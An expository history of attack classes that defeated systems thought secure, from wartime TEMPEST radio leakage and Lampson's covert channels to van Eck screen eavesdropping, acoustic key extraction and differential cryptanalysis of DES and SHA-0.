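# Unforeseen attack classes against systems believed secure, from TEMPEST to Spectre

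## What it means to judge a system secure

In computer security, an attack class is a family of attacks that break an assumption about a system in the same way, whereas a bug is a single mistake in one product that one correction removes. Since the 1940s, a handful of new attack classes have defeated equipment that competent people had examined and judged secure. Cipher machines gave off radio signals from which an eavesdropper could recover the message, a problem later codenamed TEMPEST. Later attacks used compilers to insert hidden back doors into programs, recovered secret keys from the time or power that a calculation uses, and forced chips to miscalculate. The 2010s added Rowhammer, in which a program reads some memory cells so often that it alters neighbouring cells it has no right to touch, and Spectre, which extracts secrets from work that a processor starts ahead of time and then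 discards.

In most cases, the designers were right that their system resisted the attacks they had considered, but they had not considered everything an attacker could do.

### Threat models

Security engineers call such a list a threat model. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who write internet standards, define it by the attacker's assumed capabilities: what information the attacker has, how much computing power, and how much control over the system. A threat model names the threats that the designers mean to resist and rules others out of scope. Some have to be ruled out, because an attacker with enough determination and money can break nearly every system. The guide's own model for the internet assumes that the attacker can read, delete, alter and forge any message on the network, but that nobody has broken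 into the computers at either end. Farrell (2019), in *We're gonna need a bigger threat model*, argued that protocol designers could no longer generally trust those computers.

Safes show how a correct judgement can hold inside a threat model and fail outside it. Testers rate a safe by time, as Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, explains. They drill a sample in a laboratory with the best equipment on the market and record how long it holds out. The best ratings from Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body, are for 15, 30 and 60 minutes. That sounds feeble, but it is useful: if a safe resists drilling for 30 minutes and a guard passes every 20, a burglar with a drill has a problem. (Even this much assumes that nobody invents a better drill after the test.)

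Many such safes have an ordinary dial lock that a practised person can open through the dial, with a pencil and paper, working by feel and measurement rather than with the stethoscope seen in films. Behind the dial are three wheels, each with a notch in its rim, and above them a bar that drops and frees the bolt only when all three notches line up beneath it. No factory makes the wheels perfectly equal, so the bar rests on the largest one. When that wheel's notch comes round, the bar sinks very slightly, which narrows the play in the dial by a fraction of a graduation. Someone who measures that play patiently can find the numbers one at a time. If the wheels were perfectly equal, the bar would rest on all three at once, and the play would not change until the whole combination was right.

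With 66 distinguishable positions on each of three wheels, an attacker who tries every combination faces 66³ = 287,496 trials. One who finds each wheel's position separately needs about three times 66, and Blaze puts the maximum at 203. This second method usually takes 30 to 60 minutes, leaves essentially no trace, and can be spread over several visits, though the drill rating is still accurate.

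The same arithmetic applies to electronics. *Every Threat Model is Wrong*, a talk by Gruss, a researcher at Graz University of Technology, describes a program that checks a six-digit login code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong one. An attacker who can see how far the check got needs at most 60 guesses instead of a million. Any leak of partial progress lets an attacker work on each part of a secret separately, so the numbers of possibilities are added instead of multiplied. Many of the attacks in this history work for this reason.

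Lockmakers knew about dial manipulation. They sell locks designed to resist an expert for twenty hours, and a version with plastic wheels for customers who worry about X-rays. Only a buyer who looked no further than the drill rating would have left manipulation out of the threat model. An attack can therefore fall outside a model because nobody thought of it or because somebody preferred not to deal with it, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which. Gruss is blunt about deliberate omission, noting that processor makers sometimes respond to a working attack on their products by saying it is "not part of our threat model", which doesn't help a customer whose data the attack exposes.

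### Bugs, instances and classes

Most security flaws reveal nothing new about how systems can be attacked. For example, the image editor that Google shipped with Android in 2018 had a bug that left the cropped part of a picture in the file, even if the user had cropped it to hide a credit card number. Researchers noticed in 2023. When a programmer forgets to check the length of an input and an attacker uses the excess to overwrite nearby memory, the attack is a new instance of a class that textbooks already cover.

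A new class of attack is rarer than a single implementation error and harder to deal with. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) distinguishes papers that exploit one such error from papers that force a whole field to revisit its beliefs. Its example of the second kind is return-oriented programming. Defenders had commonly assumed that an attacker who could not insert malicious code into a program could not make it do malicious things. Researchers then showed that an attacker can do so by stringing together fragments of the program's own code. No particular program was at fault, so fixing any one of them would not have solved the problem.

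The working test, then, is whether the attack broke an assumption that the designers had not written down or had thought harmless. Some cases are borderline. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, counts the cropping flaw among the "unknown unknowns", properties whose importance nobody recognises until an attacker exploits their absence. That seems too generous, because the designers, if asked, would have said at once that a crop must remove the picture. Spectre is a better fit. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, reports the argument that Spectre is not a bug in the traditional sense, since the processor features it exploits work as designed, though Randal still calls it a flaw in how chip makers implemented them.

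### What a security proof covers

A proof that a system is secure gives certainty only about a mathematical model of the system, so it does not remove the problem of incomplete lists. As Böhme describes it, such a proof shows that certain properties hold within the model if certain assumptions are true. Only observation can establish whether the physical machine resembles the model. Herley and van Oorschot complain that their colleagues constantly confuse claims about the model with claims about the machine, and they think the phrase "provable security" is partly to blame.

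The standard illustration is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. In 2013 its developers published a proof that information could not flow between programs in violation of the stated policy. The proof took 200,000 lines for a kernel of 8,700, and the profession rightly treated it as a milestone. Spectre nevertheless allowed an attacker to infer secrets on such a system from small differences in execution time. The attack did not depend on a mistake in the proof, because the property proved did not cover timing. A version of SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers, had a similar weakness. Cryptographers had proved it secure in a model that ignored how real software reports errors, and attackers could learn parts of an encrypted message by sending small fragments and watching how the receiving machine reacted.

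Proofs are still valuable for the parts of a system they cover. *The HACMS program* (2017), an account of an American military research programme on verified software, describes how John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, but they were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. About six years of processor time turned up no errors in the middle part of CompCert, where every other compiler he tested had some. The designers of DFC, a cipher entered in the 1990s competition for an American encryption standard, conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability," as the standards agency NIST quotes in its *Status Report on the First Round* (1999).

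### Layers of abstraction

The assumptions that failed were very often about the machine, and these are hard to see because engineers build machines in layers. The top layer is the program as its author wrote it. Beneath it is the instruction set, the operations described in the processor's official manual. The microarchitecture is the internal machinery that carries out those operations, including small, fast memories called caches and units that predict what the program will do next. This machinery is made of physical circuits that switch voltages, draw current, warm up and radiate.

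Engineers keep the layers separate so that programmers don't have to think about voltages and chip makers can speed up new models without breaking a promise about exact timings. Each layer's specification for the layer above therefore covers results and omits almost everything else. For an instruction that loads a number from memory, for example, the manual specifies which number arrives but not how long it takes. The load may take a few processor cycles if the cache holds the number and a couple of hundred if not, depending on what other programs have been doing recently. Someone reasoning at the level of the instruction set cannot express that difference, let alone prove it harmless.

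Spectre exploits what a processor leaves behind when it guesses wrongly. The processor erases the results of the wasted work from everything the manual describes, but traces stay in the microarchitecture, where another program can measure them. Randal points out that the papers behind these designs, from the 1960s on, measured performance and paid little or no attention to security. Randal calls this attitude "naive complacency", although the groundwork came decades before anyone considered attacks through the microarchitecture.

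People sometimes notice the lower layer but don't consider what it means for security. In *Side Channels*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson recalls learning to program on an IBM 1401 in Glasgow in 1972. A radio in the machine room, tuned to the computer's clock frequency, gave a loud whistle that varied with the data. Some users found this useful for debugging, and a schoolfriend of Anderson's wrote routines of different lengths so that the machine could play a tune. None of them thought that an eavesdropper might use the whistle.

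### Lampson's confinement problem

A year later Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, published the first general statement in the open literature that a resource never meant for communication can carry information. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on confidential data. Even if the access controls work perfectly, the service may still be able to pass the data to the program's owner. Preventing this is the confinement problem.

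The three-page note lists ways a service can leak data, from the least subtle to the most. The service can write the data to a file that its owner reads later, send a message, or encode a few bits in the bill. If the system forbids two programs to read and write the same file at once, the service can send one bit by either opening a file or leaving it closed. An accomplice reads the bit by trying to open the same file. With two more files as clocks, they can pass a steady stream of bits. Finally, the service can alternate between calculating and using the disk while the accomplice observes how quickly the machine responds. Lampson credits the file and disk examples to A.G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

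A signal of that last sort is faint and noisy, but Lampson observed that noise only slows it down. So long as the effect on the system is not zero, a suitable code will get the message through. Information theory gives the rate. If the accomplice misreads each signal with probability *p*, the most that one signal can convey is

1 − H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

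Suppose the accomplice reads the signal correctly 51 times in 100, barely better than chance. Each signal carries about 0.0003 bits, so sending one bit reliably takes about 3,500 signals. At a thousand signals a second, the accomplice can still receive a 256-bit secret key in about 15 minutes.

Lampson's first remedy, total isolation, would work but is impractical, because even sharing the processor's time counts as contact. Otherwise the supervisor, the trusted core of the operating system, has to close every channel. It can make the service's use of each channel match what the customer specified in advance, by slowing the service or adding pointless disk traffic, or it can only limit how much leaks. Either approach requires someone to list the channels, and Lampson thought a rigorous method of finding them all was unlikely to exist for a system of even moderate complexity. His examples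 covered the full range he could think of, and he assumed for the sake of argument that they were sufficient. Another program could observe all of them. They don't include radio, power or sound, although two governments had by then spent years trying to stop such leaks from their own cipher machines.

### Covert channels and side channels

The service in Lampson's example leaks information on purpose. He called a channel covert if its designers had not intended it to transfer information at all, and he classed the locked-file trick separately, as a storage channel. Later writers use the term "covert channel" more broadly for any unintended signal that two cooperating programs use to pass information across a barrier. In a side channel, an honest program leaks a secret unintentionally because its running time or power use depends on that secret, and an attacker measures the time or power.

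The same cache can serve as a side channel or a covert channel, and Randal notes that the literature sometimes blurs the terms. Defenders need to distinguish them because they require different defenses. Against a side channel, defenders can rewrite the victim, for example as constant-time code, whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. This does not stop a covert channel, because the sender leaks information deliberately and will use whatever signal is still available, so defenders have to change the shared resource itself.

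### How the cases were chosen

This history includes an attack if it passes the test above, competent people had judged its target secure, and either someone has demonstrated the attack publicly or a government has released documents describing it. Most of the cases involve hardware, where manuals leave out much of what a device does, and the main exceptions involve compilers.

Studying only systems that failed reveals little by itself about the systems that held. Nor could anyone simply compile a matching list of secure systems. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. A system that has survived for thirty years may be sound, or the people capable of breaking it may not have been interested enough to try. Anderson concludes that engineers have erred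 in both directions on side channels, consistently underestimating some while spending unreasonable sums on defending against others.

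## From 1943: secrets leaking as radio waves and sound

During the Second World War, the American army and navy protected much of their teleprinter traffic with one-time tape. A Bell Telephone device, the 131-B2 mixer, combined each character of the message with one from a punched tape of random characters. If the tape is truly random and never reused, no amount of calculation can recover the message from the output. Bell had assured the military that the equipment was secure, which was true of the cipher.

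In 1943 a researcher at Bell's laboratories was testing one of these mixers when he noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab each time the machine stepped. On closer inspection, he found that he could read the message from the spikes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own, kept the story classified until April 2008, according to the trade magazine Interference Technology. The story appears in *TEMPEST*, a 1972 article by Jeffrey Friedman in an internal NSA journal.

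### The 131-B2 mixer

Bell reported the discovery to the Army Signal Corps, whose officers doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals outside a laboratory. With a war on, they wanted proof before disrupting their communications. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet across the road from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had about 75 per cent of the text the centre had been processing.

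That convinced the Signal Corps, which asked Bell for a remedy. In about six months, Bell found that the signals escaped as radio waves, as magnetic fields, and along power and signal lines. It proposed shielding, filtering and masking (drowning the signal in noise), and built a modified mixer that used the first two. The Signal Corps rejected it because the enclosure needed to contain the signals covered almost the whole machine, trapping heat, making maintenance very difficult and keeping operators from some of the controls. Every mixer in the field would also have had to come back for rebuilding.

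Instead, the Signal Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. That zone reached only about 50 feet in each direction, although Bell's engineers had just read the traffic from 80 feet away.

After the war, most of the people involved went home, and the army dispersed or destroyed the files. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the problem while experimenting with the same model of mixer, and read plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. New filters worked fairly well on the lines but had no effect on the radio waves. Under a new rule, intelligence stations therefore had to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once, or obtain a waiver. NSA admits that the 200 feet was arbitrary. It was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain. According to Aldrich, a historian of British intelligence,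 the rediscovery prompted the British government to create a separate agency for communications security. That agency later became the defensive arm of GCHQ, the British counterpart of NSA.

NSA and its predecessor then tested their other cipher machines, and every one radiated. In machines with rotors, the voltage on the power line also fluctuated with the number of rotors moving. Academic researchers exploited the same kind of leak in chips in the 1990s and called the technique power analysis. NSA gave the whole problem the cover name TEMPEST.

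### Why switching radiates, and how to contain it

A steady current produces a steady magnetic field, but a changing current also sends out an electromagnetic wave. Whenever a relay or transistor switches, the current in the attached wire changes abruptly and the wire acts as a small transmitting antenna. Faster changes radiate more strongly, so an eavesdropper mostly receives the edges of a digital signal, where it switches on or off. A teleprinter of the period formed each character from five on-or-off elements, and each element made its own spike.

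Engineers first tried to disguise the pattern. By 1955 they had modified teleprinters so that all the relays operated together and produced one spike per character instead of five. But the height of the spike still varied with the character, and analysts could still read it quickly. A ten-wire system would have made every character look identical from outside, but engineers could not keep it in balance. Someone also tried replacing the electrical parts with hydraulic ones.

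In late 1956 the Naval Research Laboratory had more success by weakening the signal at its source. Its circuits switched one or two volts instead of 60 or 120, with currents in millionths of an ampere instead of thousandths. Component signals that had been exploitable, in theory, at half a mile became undetectable beyond 20 feet. As with the wartime mixer, users found the defence too awkward. They worried that the low voltages would be unreliable over long cables and switchboards, so NSA made them optional on several machines, and almost all the installations lacked full suppression.

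The remaining defences each deal with one route. A metal enclosure stops radio waves if it has no gaps, which is difficult when the machine needs cables, ventilation and an operator. A filter on a cable lets the slow mains current or the intended signal through and blocks higher frequencies, but it can't easily remove a leak at the same frequencies as the intended signal. Distance helps because waves spread out as they travel. In open space, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. Magnetic fields close to the source fade much faster, and even strong ones disappear within about 30 feet.

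Red/black separation prevents secrets from leaking through equipment that is supposed to transmit. Engineers class equipment as red if it carries confidential data in readable form, and as black if it carries unclassified or encrypted data. *Soft Tempest* (Kuhn and Anderson, 1998) describes how government installations isolate red equipment from black with shields and filters, since a radio modem beside a red cable may pick up the plaintext and broadcast it. A cipher machine is the hardest to isolate because it has to connect to both red and black equipment.

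This separation failed at the French embassy in London. GCHQ and MI5, the British domestic security service, had failed to break the French diplomatic cipher. In 1960 MI5's scientists noticed a faint second signal on the line that carried the encrypted traffic, and it turned out to be the plain text. Crypto Museum, a Dutch site on the history of cipher equipment, lists this as Operation STOCKADE and says the British read the embassy's traffic from 1960 to 1963.

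### The sound of a cipher machine

MI5 and GCHQ had already used sound against another embassy. In 1956, in Operation ENGULF, they listened through a telephone tap to a Hagelin cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London. The machine encrypted with a set of wheels, which a clerk had to turn to new starting positions when the settings changed. By counting the clicks this made, the listeners could work out the positions of some of the wheels. That left the codebreakers with far fewer settings to try before they could decrypt messages.

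Most details of both operations come from *Spycatcher*, the memoir of Peter Wright, the MI5 scientist who took part in them. Wright was not a detached witness, and CIA's *Review To Catch A Spy* (2025) describes him as gifted but "prideful and irascible". But the method is credible. NSA reports that ordinary microphones, probably planted to overhear conversation, could pick up machine sounds well enough for an analyst to exploit, and that American officials found such microphones in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow.

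NSA's tests also showed that a sheet of paper between a keyboard and the microphone usually spoiled the recording. From outside the room, an eavesdropper needed a direct path to the equipment, but a large parabolic antenna could then pick up the sound from hundreds of feet away. Inside the room, a bugged telephone or one left off the hook was enough. Acoustic tiles, which people installed to make a room more private, helped the eavesdropper because they removed echoes and made the recording clearer.

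### Reading a screen with a television set

The open literature mentioned electromagnetic leakage from computers as early as 1967, but few people outside government worried about it. Businesses left their computers unprotected because they believed that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could reconstruct data from stray radiation. This changed after van Eck, working at the laboratories of the Dutch post and telephone company, showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985) that it could be done with an ordinary black-and-white television.

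The screens of the time were cathode-ray tubes, in which a beam of electrons swept across the glass line by line, from top to bottom, while a varying voltage made each spot bright or dark. Televisions drew their pictures the same way. The terminal amplified its video signal to several hundred volts, far more than any other data signal inside it, so the video signal usually dominated the radiation the terminal gave off.

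A television receives only a narrow band of frequencies, and one might expect that to yield only a fragment of the picture. Van Eck explained why it yields the whole. If each bit of the video signal lasts a time *T*, the power of the signal at frequency *f* is roughly proportional to

(sin(π*fT*) / π*fT*)²,

which on average falls with the square of the frequency. The circuits, however, radiate better at higher frequencies, and their effectiveness rises with the square of the frequency. The two effects cancel, so the radiated power is roughly proportional to sin²(π*fT*), a row of equally tall humps that continues up to hundreds of megahertz. Each hump contains enough to restore the entire video signal, so an eavesdropper can tune to whichever comes in best. Real terminals were less tidy than the formula. On the one he measured, resonances near 125 and 210 megahertz raised the emission by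 up to 15 decibels, or about thirty times in power.

The signal also repeats, because a terminal has to redraw its picture dozens of times a second even if nothing on it changes. An eavesdropper can average successive copies to partly cancel the noise, which varies from copy to copy while the picture stays the same. Averaging *n* copies reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*. For the workstation that Kuhn and Anderson later used, which redrew its screen 68.7 times a second, ten seconds of recording would reduce the noise about 26-fold.

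The radiation lacked only the timing pulses that a television needs to start each line and each picture, so the image drifted across the screen. Van Eck generated these pulses with two adjustable oscillators, one for the lines and one for the pictures. Because the line rate is the picture rate multiplied by the number of lines, adding a cheap frequency divider left only one dial to adjust. The additions cost about $15, and he thought that any electronics amateur could design and build them in a few days.

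He obtained a clear picture at about 50 metres from terminals in plastic cases and about 10 metres from those in metal. His better-known figure of one kilometre is an estimate that assumes a better antenna, helpful reflections and reception at the terminal's strongest frequencies. In February 1985 he repeated the experiment in London with the BBC, using a van with a ten-metre mast. Many people watched in broad daylight, but nobody asked what the crew was doing. Some viewers in the Netherlands had already picked up such signals by accident, and complained to the radio authorities that their televisions were showing information from a nearby travel agency.

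None of the terminals he tested exceeded the proposed limits on radio interference. Regulators had designed those limits to protect other people's reception, and a signal too weak to disrupt reception can still be strong enough to read. Full shielding might double or triple the price of a terminal. Terminals in the same room didn't mask one another's signals, because each had its own resonant frequencies. His cheaper proposal, at about $20, was to draw the lines of the screen in a secret, changing order, so that a television would show only a jumble. He recommended this for homes and offices but conceded that sophisticated equipment might still decode it.

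### Software that controls its own radiation

In *Soft Tempest*, Kuhn and Anderson turned the screen into a deliberate transmitter. Their program exploits the fact that a computer knows exactly when the electron beam will reach each pixel. It sets the brightness of every pixel so that the beam follows an ordinary AM radio signal,

*s*(*t*) = *A* cos(2π*f*<sub>c</sub>*t*) · [1 + *m* cos(2π*f*<sub>t</sub>*t*)],

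where *f*<sub>c</sub> is the frequency to which the listener tunes, *f*<sub>t</sub> is the audible tone, *A* is the strength and *m* is how deeply the tone modulates the signal. The screen fills with stripes and a cheap radio nearby plays the tone. With one tone for 0 and another for 1, the program can send about 50 bits a second to a radio and cassette recorder that together cost about $100. At that rate a 256-bit key takes about five seconds, before any allowance for error correction.

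This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, but it uses a signal that was not on his list. The attacker must first get malicious software onto the machine, and because the stripes are visible, the program would have to wait until the office was empty. A subtler version hides the signal in a fine chequered pattern that looks plain grey to the user but radiates strongly. One test image showed the word "Oxford" on the monitor and "Cambridge" on the eavesdropper's receiver.

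They used the same discovery to build a defence. Their receiver picked up only the finest horizontal detail, roughly the top 30 per cent of the range of spatial frequencies on the screen. Removing that detail from the fonts softened the edges of the letters so slightly that users could hardly tell, but the text vanished from the receiver, even with the antenna right next to the monitor. They estimated the protection at 10 to 20 decibels, a reduction of 10 to 100 times in power, which in open space would shorten an eavesdropper's range by a factor of about three to ten. The fonts protect only text on a screen, and for diplomatic work they still wanted hardware shielding.

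Some test standards for shielded equipment apparently covered only signals that originate inside it. A reader of an early draft told Kuhn and Anderson that he had directed a 10-gigahertz microwave beam at American equipment with a TEMPEST certificate and recovered data from the reflection. If he was right, the certification tests had missed attacks that use a signal from outside.

### Keyboards, laptops and chips

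By 1973 NSA had recorded the keyboard of a small cipher machine over a telephone line, from about 25 miles away, and found that each key had its own sound. Dmitri Asonov and Rakesh Agrawal of IBM published the same finding about computer keyboards in 2004. They trained a neural network on labelled clicks, and it then identified the correct key out of 30 for 79 per cent of new clicks. The keys sound different partly because each sits at a different place on a circuit board that vibrates slightly when struck.

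Their attacker needed recordings of known keystrokes for training. A year later, Li Zhuang and colleagues at Berkeley did without them. Their program grouped similar clicks and used the statistics of English to guess which letter each group stood for. From ten minutes of typing, it recovered up to 96 per cent of the characters. In 2023, Joshua Harrison and colleagues used deep learning to identify 95 per cent of a laptop's keystrokes through a nearby phone and 93 per cent through the audio of a Zoom call. They trained and tested on the same laptop, so accuracy would probably be lower on a laptop the model hadn't been trained on. Being able to use the victim's own microphone over Zoom matters more than the small loss of accuracy.

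In *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (2014), Genkin, Shamir and Tromer recovered complete 4096-bit keys from the sounds of laptops running GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. They needed about an hour, with either a mobile phone beside the laptop or a more sensitive microphone ten metres away. It was less obvious that a processor would make informative sounds than a machine with moving parts, because a processor performs billions of steps a second and an ordinary microphone detects nothing above about 20,000 vibrations a second. A 2011 survey had judged that acoustic measurements of such devices were likely to be poor.

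The sound comes from components near the processor that regulate its voltage. They vibrate as its power consumption changes, which some people hear as a faint whine. A microphone can't pick out individual instructions this way, so the attackers made the laptop repeat one revealing operation thousands of times. RSA encryption relies on two secret prime numbers, and anyone who learns one of them has the key. The attackers worked out one prime, *q*, a binary digit at a time from the top. For each digit, they sent the laptop, as an encrypted message, a number made up of the digits of *q* already known, then a 0, then only 1s. If the next digit of *q* was 1, this number was smaller than *q* and entered the calculation unchanged. If the digit was 0, the number was at least as large as *q*, and the software first replaced it with the remainder after division by *q*, which looked random. The multiplication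 routine followed different paths in the two cases for hundreds of milliseconds, long enough to change the sound.

An email program that decrypted new messages automatically would process the attackers' chosen numbers without the user doing anything. The attackers needed only the top half of the digits, because a known mathematical method supplies the rest, so they had about a thousand yes-or-no questions to answer.

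Genkin and colleagues checked that they were picking up sound by putting cork or thick cloth in front of the microphone, which muffled the signal. A professional metal mesh that blocks radio waves barely affected the signal, because its holes let air through. GnuPG's developers had recently added a protection against a different side channel, which made the acoustic signal stronger. After the researchers disclosed the attack, the developers changed the software to scramble incoming messages before decrypting them, which stopped this method of recovering keys. On their project page, Genkin and colleagues describe a related attack without a microphone, in which a person with suitable equipment measures the laptop's electrical potential by touching its case or from the far end of an attached cable.

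Attackers targeting a single chip usually measure its radio emissions rather than its sound. They hold a tiny coil over the part that handles the key and record its field, whereas a measurement of the power supply mixes the activity of the whole chip. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab used this method to extract a secret key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely. The weakness was in the security chip's cryptographic software and had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level security evaluations. Roche needed the device in hand, a way to open its case, and about €11,000 of equipment, but only a few minutes of recording.

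In 2025 researchers at the University of Florida and Japan's University of Electro-Communications showed that the digital microphones in many laptops leak the sound they pick up as radio waves. The microphone sends sound to the processor as a rapid stream of pulses, and an FM receiver can turn the radiation from those pulses back into speech. The team recognised up to 94 per cent of spoken digits from two metres away, through 25 centimetres of concrete, without putting any software on the laptop.

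### Does proximity make these attacks marginal?

A two-metre range still limits eavesdroppers, whereas an attacker on another continent can send a fraudulent email for nothing. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, a later paper by Kuhn, concedes that few published cases show attackers gaining a practical benefit from such leaks. In the early 1970s, American officials similarly suspected that eavesdroppers were attacking very few of their installations. They thought that any success was fragmentary, expensive and risky, and that stealing keys or listening to unencrypted conversations cost less. Commercial buyers have mostly agreed, and by 1998 almost nobody outside diplomacy and defence used shielded equipment.

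However, the shortage of published cases is weak evidence, because a receiver leaves no trace on the victim's machine and an intelligence agency that reads an embassy's traffic has good reason to keep quiet. The known successes were valuable. Besides the attack on the French embassy in London, they include one on the British embassy in Moscow, where Soviet eavesdroppers used emissions from the cipher machines to read encrypted messages.

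NSA also lists discoveries that alarmed it without proving anything. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for this, since teleprinters produced less interference to begin with. In 1962 an American officer in Japan noticed a concealed antenna at a hospital about a hundred feet from his cipher centre; by the next day it was gone. Two years later, searchers at the American embassy in Moscow found more than 40 microphones and, in the ceiling above the communications area, a large metal grid with a wire leading off somewhere.

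Whether an attacker can stay within range matters more than how close they have to be. An embassy remains on the same street for decades, surrounded by buildings that the host government controls. Someone who steals a security token can take as long as they like to measure its emissions with a coil. Polling stations let strangers come close by design, and *Emission Security*, a chapter in an earlier edition of Anderson's textbook, notes that TEMPEST became an issue for electronic voting after work by a Dutch group. For an ordinary office, the objection that an attacker must be nearby is mostly right, except that almost everyone in a meeting now has a microphone with a network connection, which was not the case in 1943.

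## From 1974: attacks that intelligence agencies knew first

NSA knew that cipher machines emit signals that reveal their secrets about four decades before van Eck showed the public how to read a screen with a television. Its lead in the mathematics of codebreaking is harder to date, because an agency that finds a mathematical attack has good reason to keep it secret and can use it without equipment near the target. Outsiders have learned about this lead from a few insiders who later spoke, changes to official standards that nobody explained at the time, and one piece of captured malware.

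### Differential cryptanalysis and DES

In the early 1970s IBM, with advice from NSA, designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The American government adopted it in 1977, and banks used it for decades. Critics at the time thought its 56-bit key was too short. Much of the cipher's strength depends on its eight substitution boxes, or S-boxes, which are fixed tables that replace one small group of bits with another. IBM built these tables to resist an attack that nobody outside IBM and NSA had heard of. Neither would explain how they had chosen the tables, and many outsiders suspected that NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

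Differential cryptanalysis works on pairs of messages. The attacker picks two messages that differ in known bits, gets both encrypted under the same key and compares the results. The difference between two groups of bits is their exclusive-or, written ⊕, which has a 1 wherever they disagree. DES mixes in its secret key with the same operation, so when two inputs *x* and *x*′ meet the same piece of key *k*,

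(*x* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*x*′ ⊕ *k*) = *x* ⊕ *x*′.

The key cancels out of the difference between two inputs to an S-box, so an attacker who knows neither input still knows the difference.

What comes out depends on the table. One row of one of DES's own boxes replaces the numbers 0 to 15, in order, with 14, 4, 13, 1, 2, 15, 11, 8, 3, 10, 6, 12, 5, 9, 0 and 7. Eight pairs of inputs differ by 1011 in binary:

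| Inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 11 | 14 and 12 | 0010 |
| 1 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 0010 |
| 2 and 9 | 13 and 10 | 0111 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 3 | 0010 |
| 4 and 15 | 2 and 7 | 0101 |
| 5 and 14 | 15 and 0 | 1111 |
| 6 and 13 | 11 and 9 | 0010 |
| 7 and 12 | 8 and 5 | 1101 |

Half the pairs give an output difference of 0010. If the box spread differences evenly, each of the 15 possible differences would appear in about one pair in 15. The rarer differences are useful too. If an attacker encrypts *x* and *x* ⊕ 1011 with this box alone and sees an output difference of 1101, the inputs to the box must have been 7 and 12. So *x* ⊕ *k* is either 7 or 12, which leaves only two of the sixteen possible values of *k*.

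DES repeats its mixing for 16 rounds, and attackers see only the input to the first and the output of the last. They therefore predict a likely difference at every round and encrypt enough pairs that some match the whole chain of predictions. Then they guess part of the last round's key, work backwards through that round and count how often the predicted difference appears. The right guess produces it more often than chance would explain.

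Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, published the method in 1990 and extended it to full DES two years later. Their best pattern reproduces itself after two rounds about once in 234 tries, and the attack needs this to happen six times in a row. Since 234⁶ is about 2⁴⁷, the attacker needs roughly that many chosen messages, or about a petabyte of data encrypted under one key, which nobody was going to supply. DES was oddly well defended against the attack. Biham and Shamir estimated that with randomly chosen S-boxes, about 2²¹ messages (two million) would have been enough. Breaking FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987 by designers who didn't know of the attack, took about two thousand.

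Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, explained why in the company's research journal in 1994. The team had known the technique by 1974 and had written rules for the S-boxes to weaken it. For each box, one rule allowed at most eight of the 32 input pairs with a given difference to produce the same output difference. IBM kept the rules secret after discussions with NSA. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

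Coppersmith was an interested party writing twenty years later, but his account is easy to check because the S-boxes had been public since 1975 and follow the design rules he described. A declassified history by the NSA historian Thomas Johnson also describes the agency helping to strengthen them. The public therefore learned of the technique at least 16 years late. The gap may be longer, since NSA evidently understood the technique well enough to want it kept quiet, and nobody has said when its analysts found it.

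Johnson's history also describes NSA pressing IBM for a 48-bit key and the two compromising on 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another. NSA had closed off the attack that only specialists knew about, but by pressing for a shorter key it helped leave DES open to this well-known one.

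### The correction to SHA-0

A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. People sign the fingerprint instead of the file, so anyone who can make two files with the same fingerprint, a collision, can move a signature from one to the other. In 1993 the American standards agency NIST published an NSA-designed hash function, now called SHA-0, with a 160-bit fingerprint. Finding a collision by brute force should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. The following year NIST announced that NSA had found a flaw, which neither agency described, and in 1995 NIST issued a corrected version, SHA-1.

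The correction was tiny. SHA-0 stretches sixteen 32-bit words of the message into eighty, making each new word from four earlier ones:

*W*<sub>t</sub> = *W*<sub>t−3</sub> ⊕ *W*<sub>t−8</sub> ⊕ *W*<sub>t−14</sub> ⊕ *W*<sub>t−16</sub>.

SHA-1 does the same and then rotates the result by one bit, which mixes the bit positions together. Without the rotation, each bit of a word depends only on the bits at the same position of the other words. An attacker planning how a small change will spread can then study a single bit position, which leaves only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, patterns to search.

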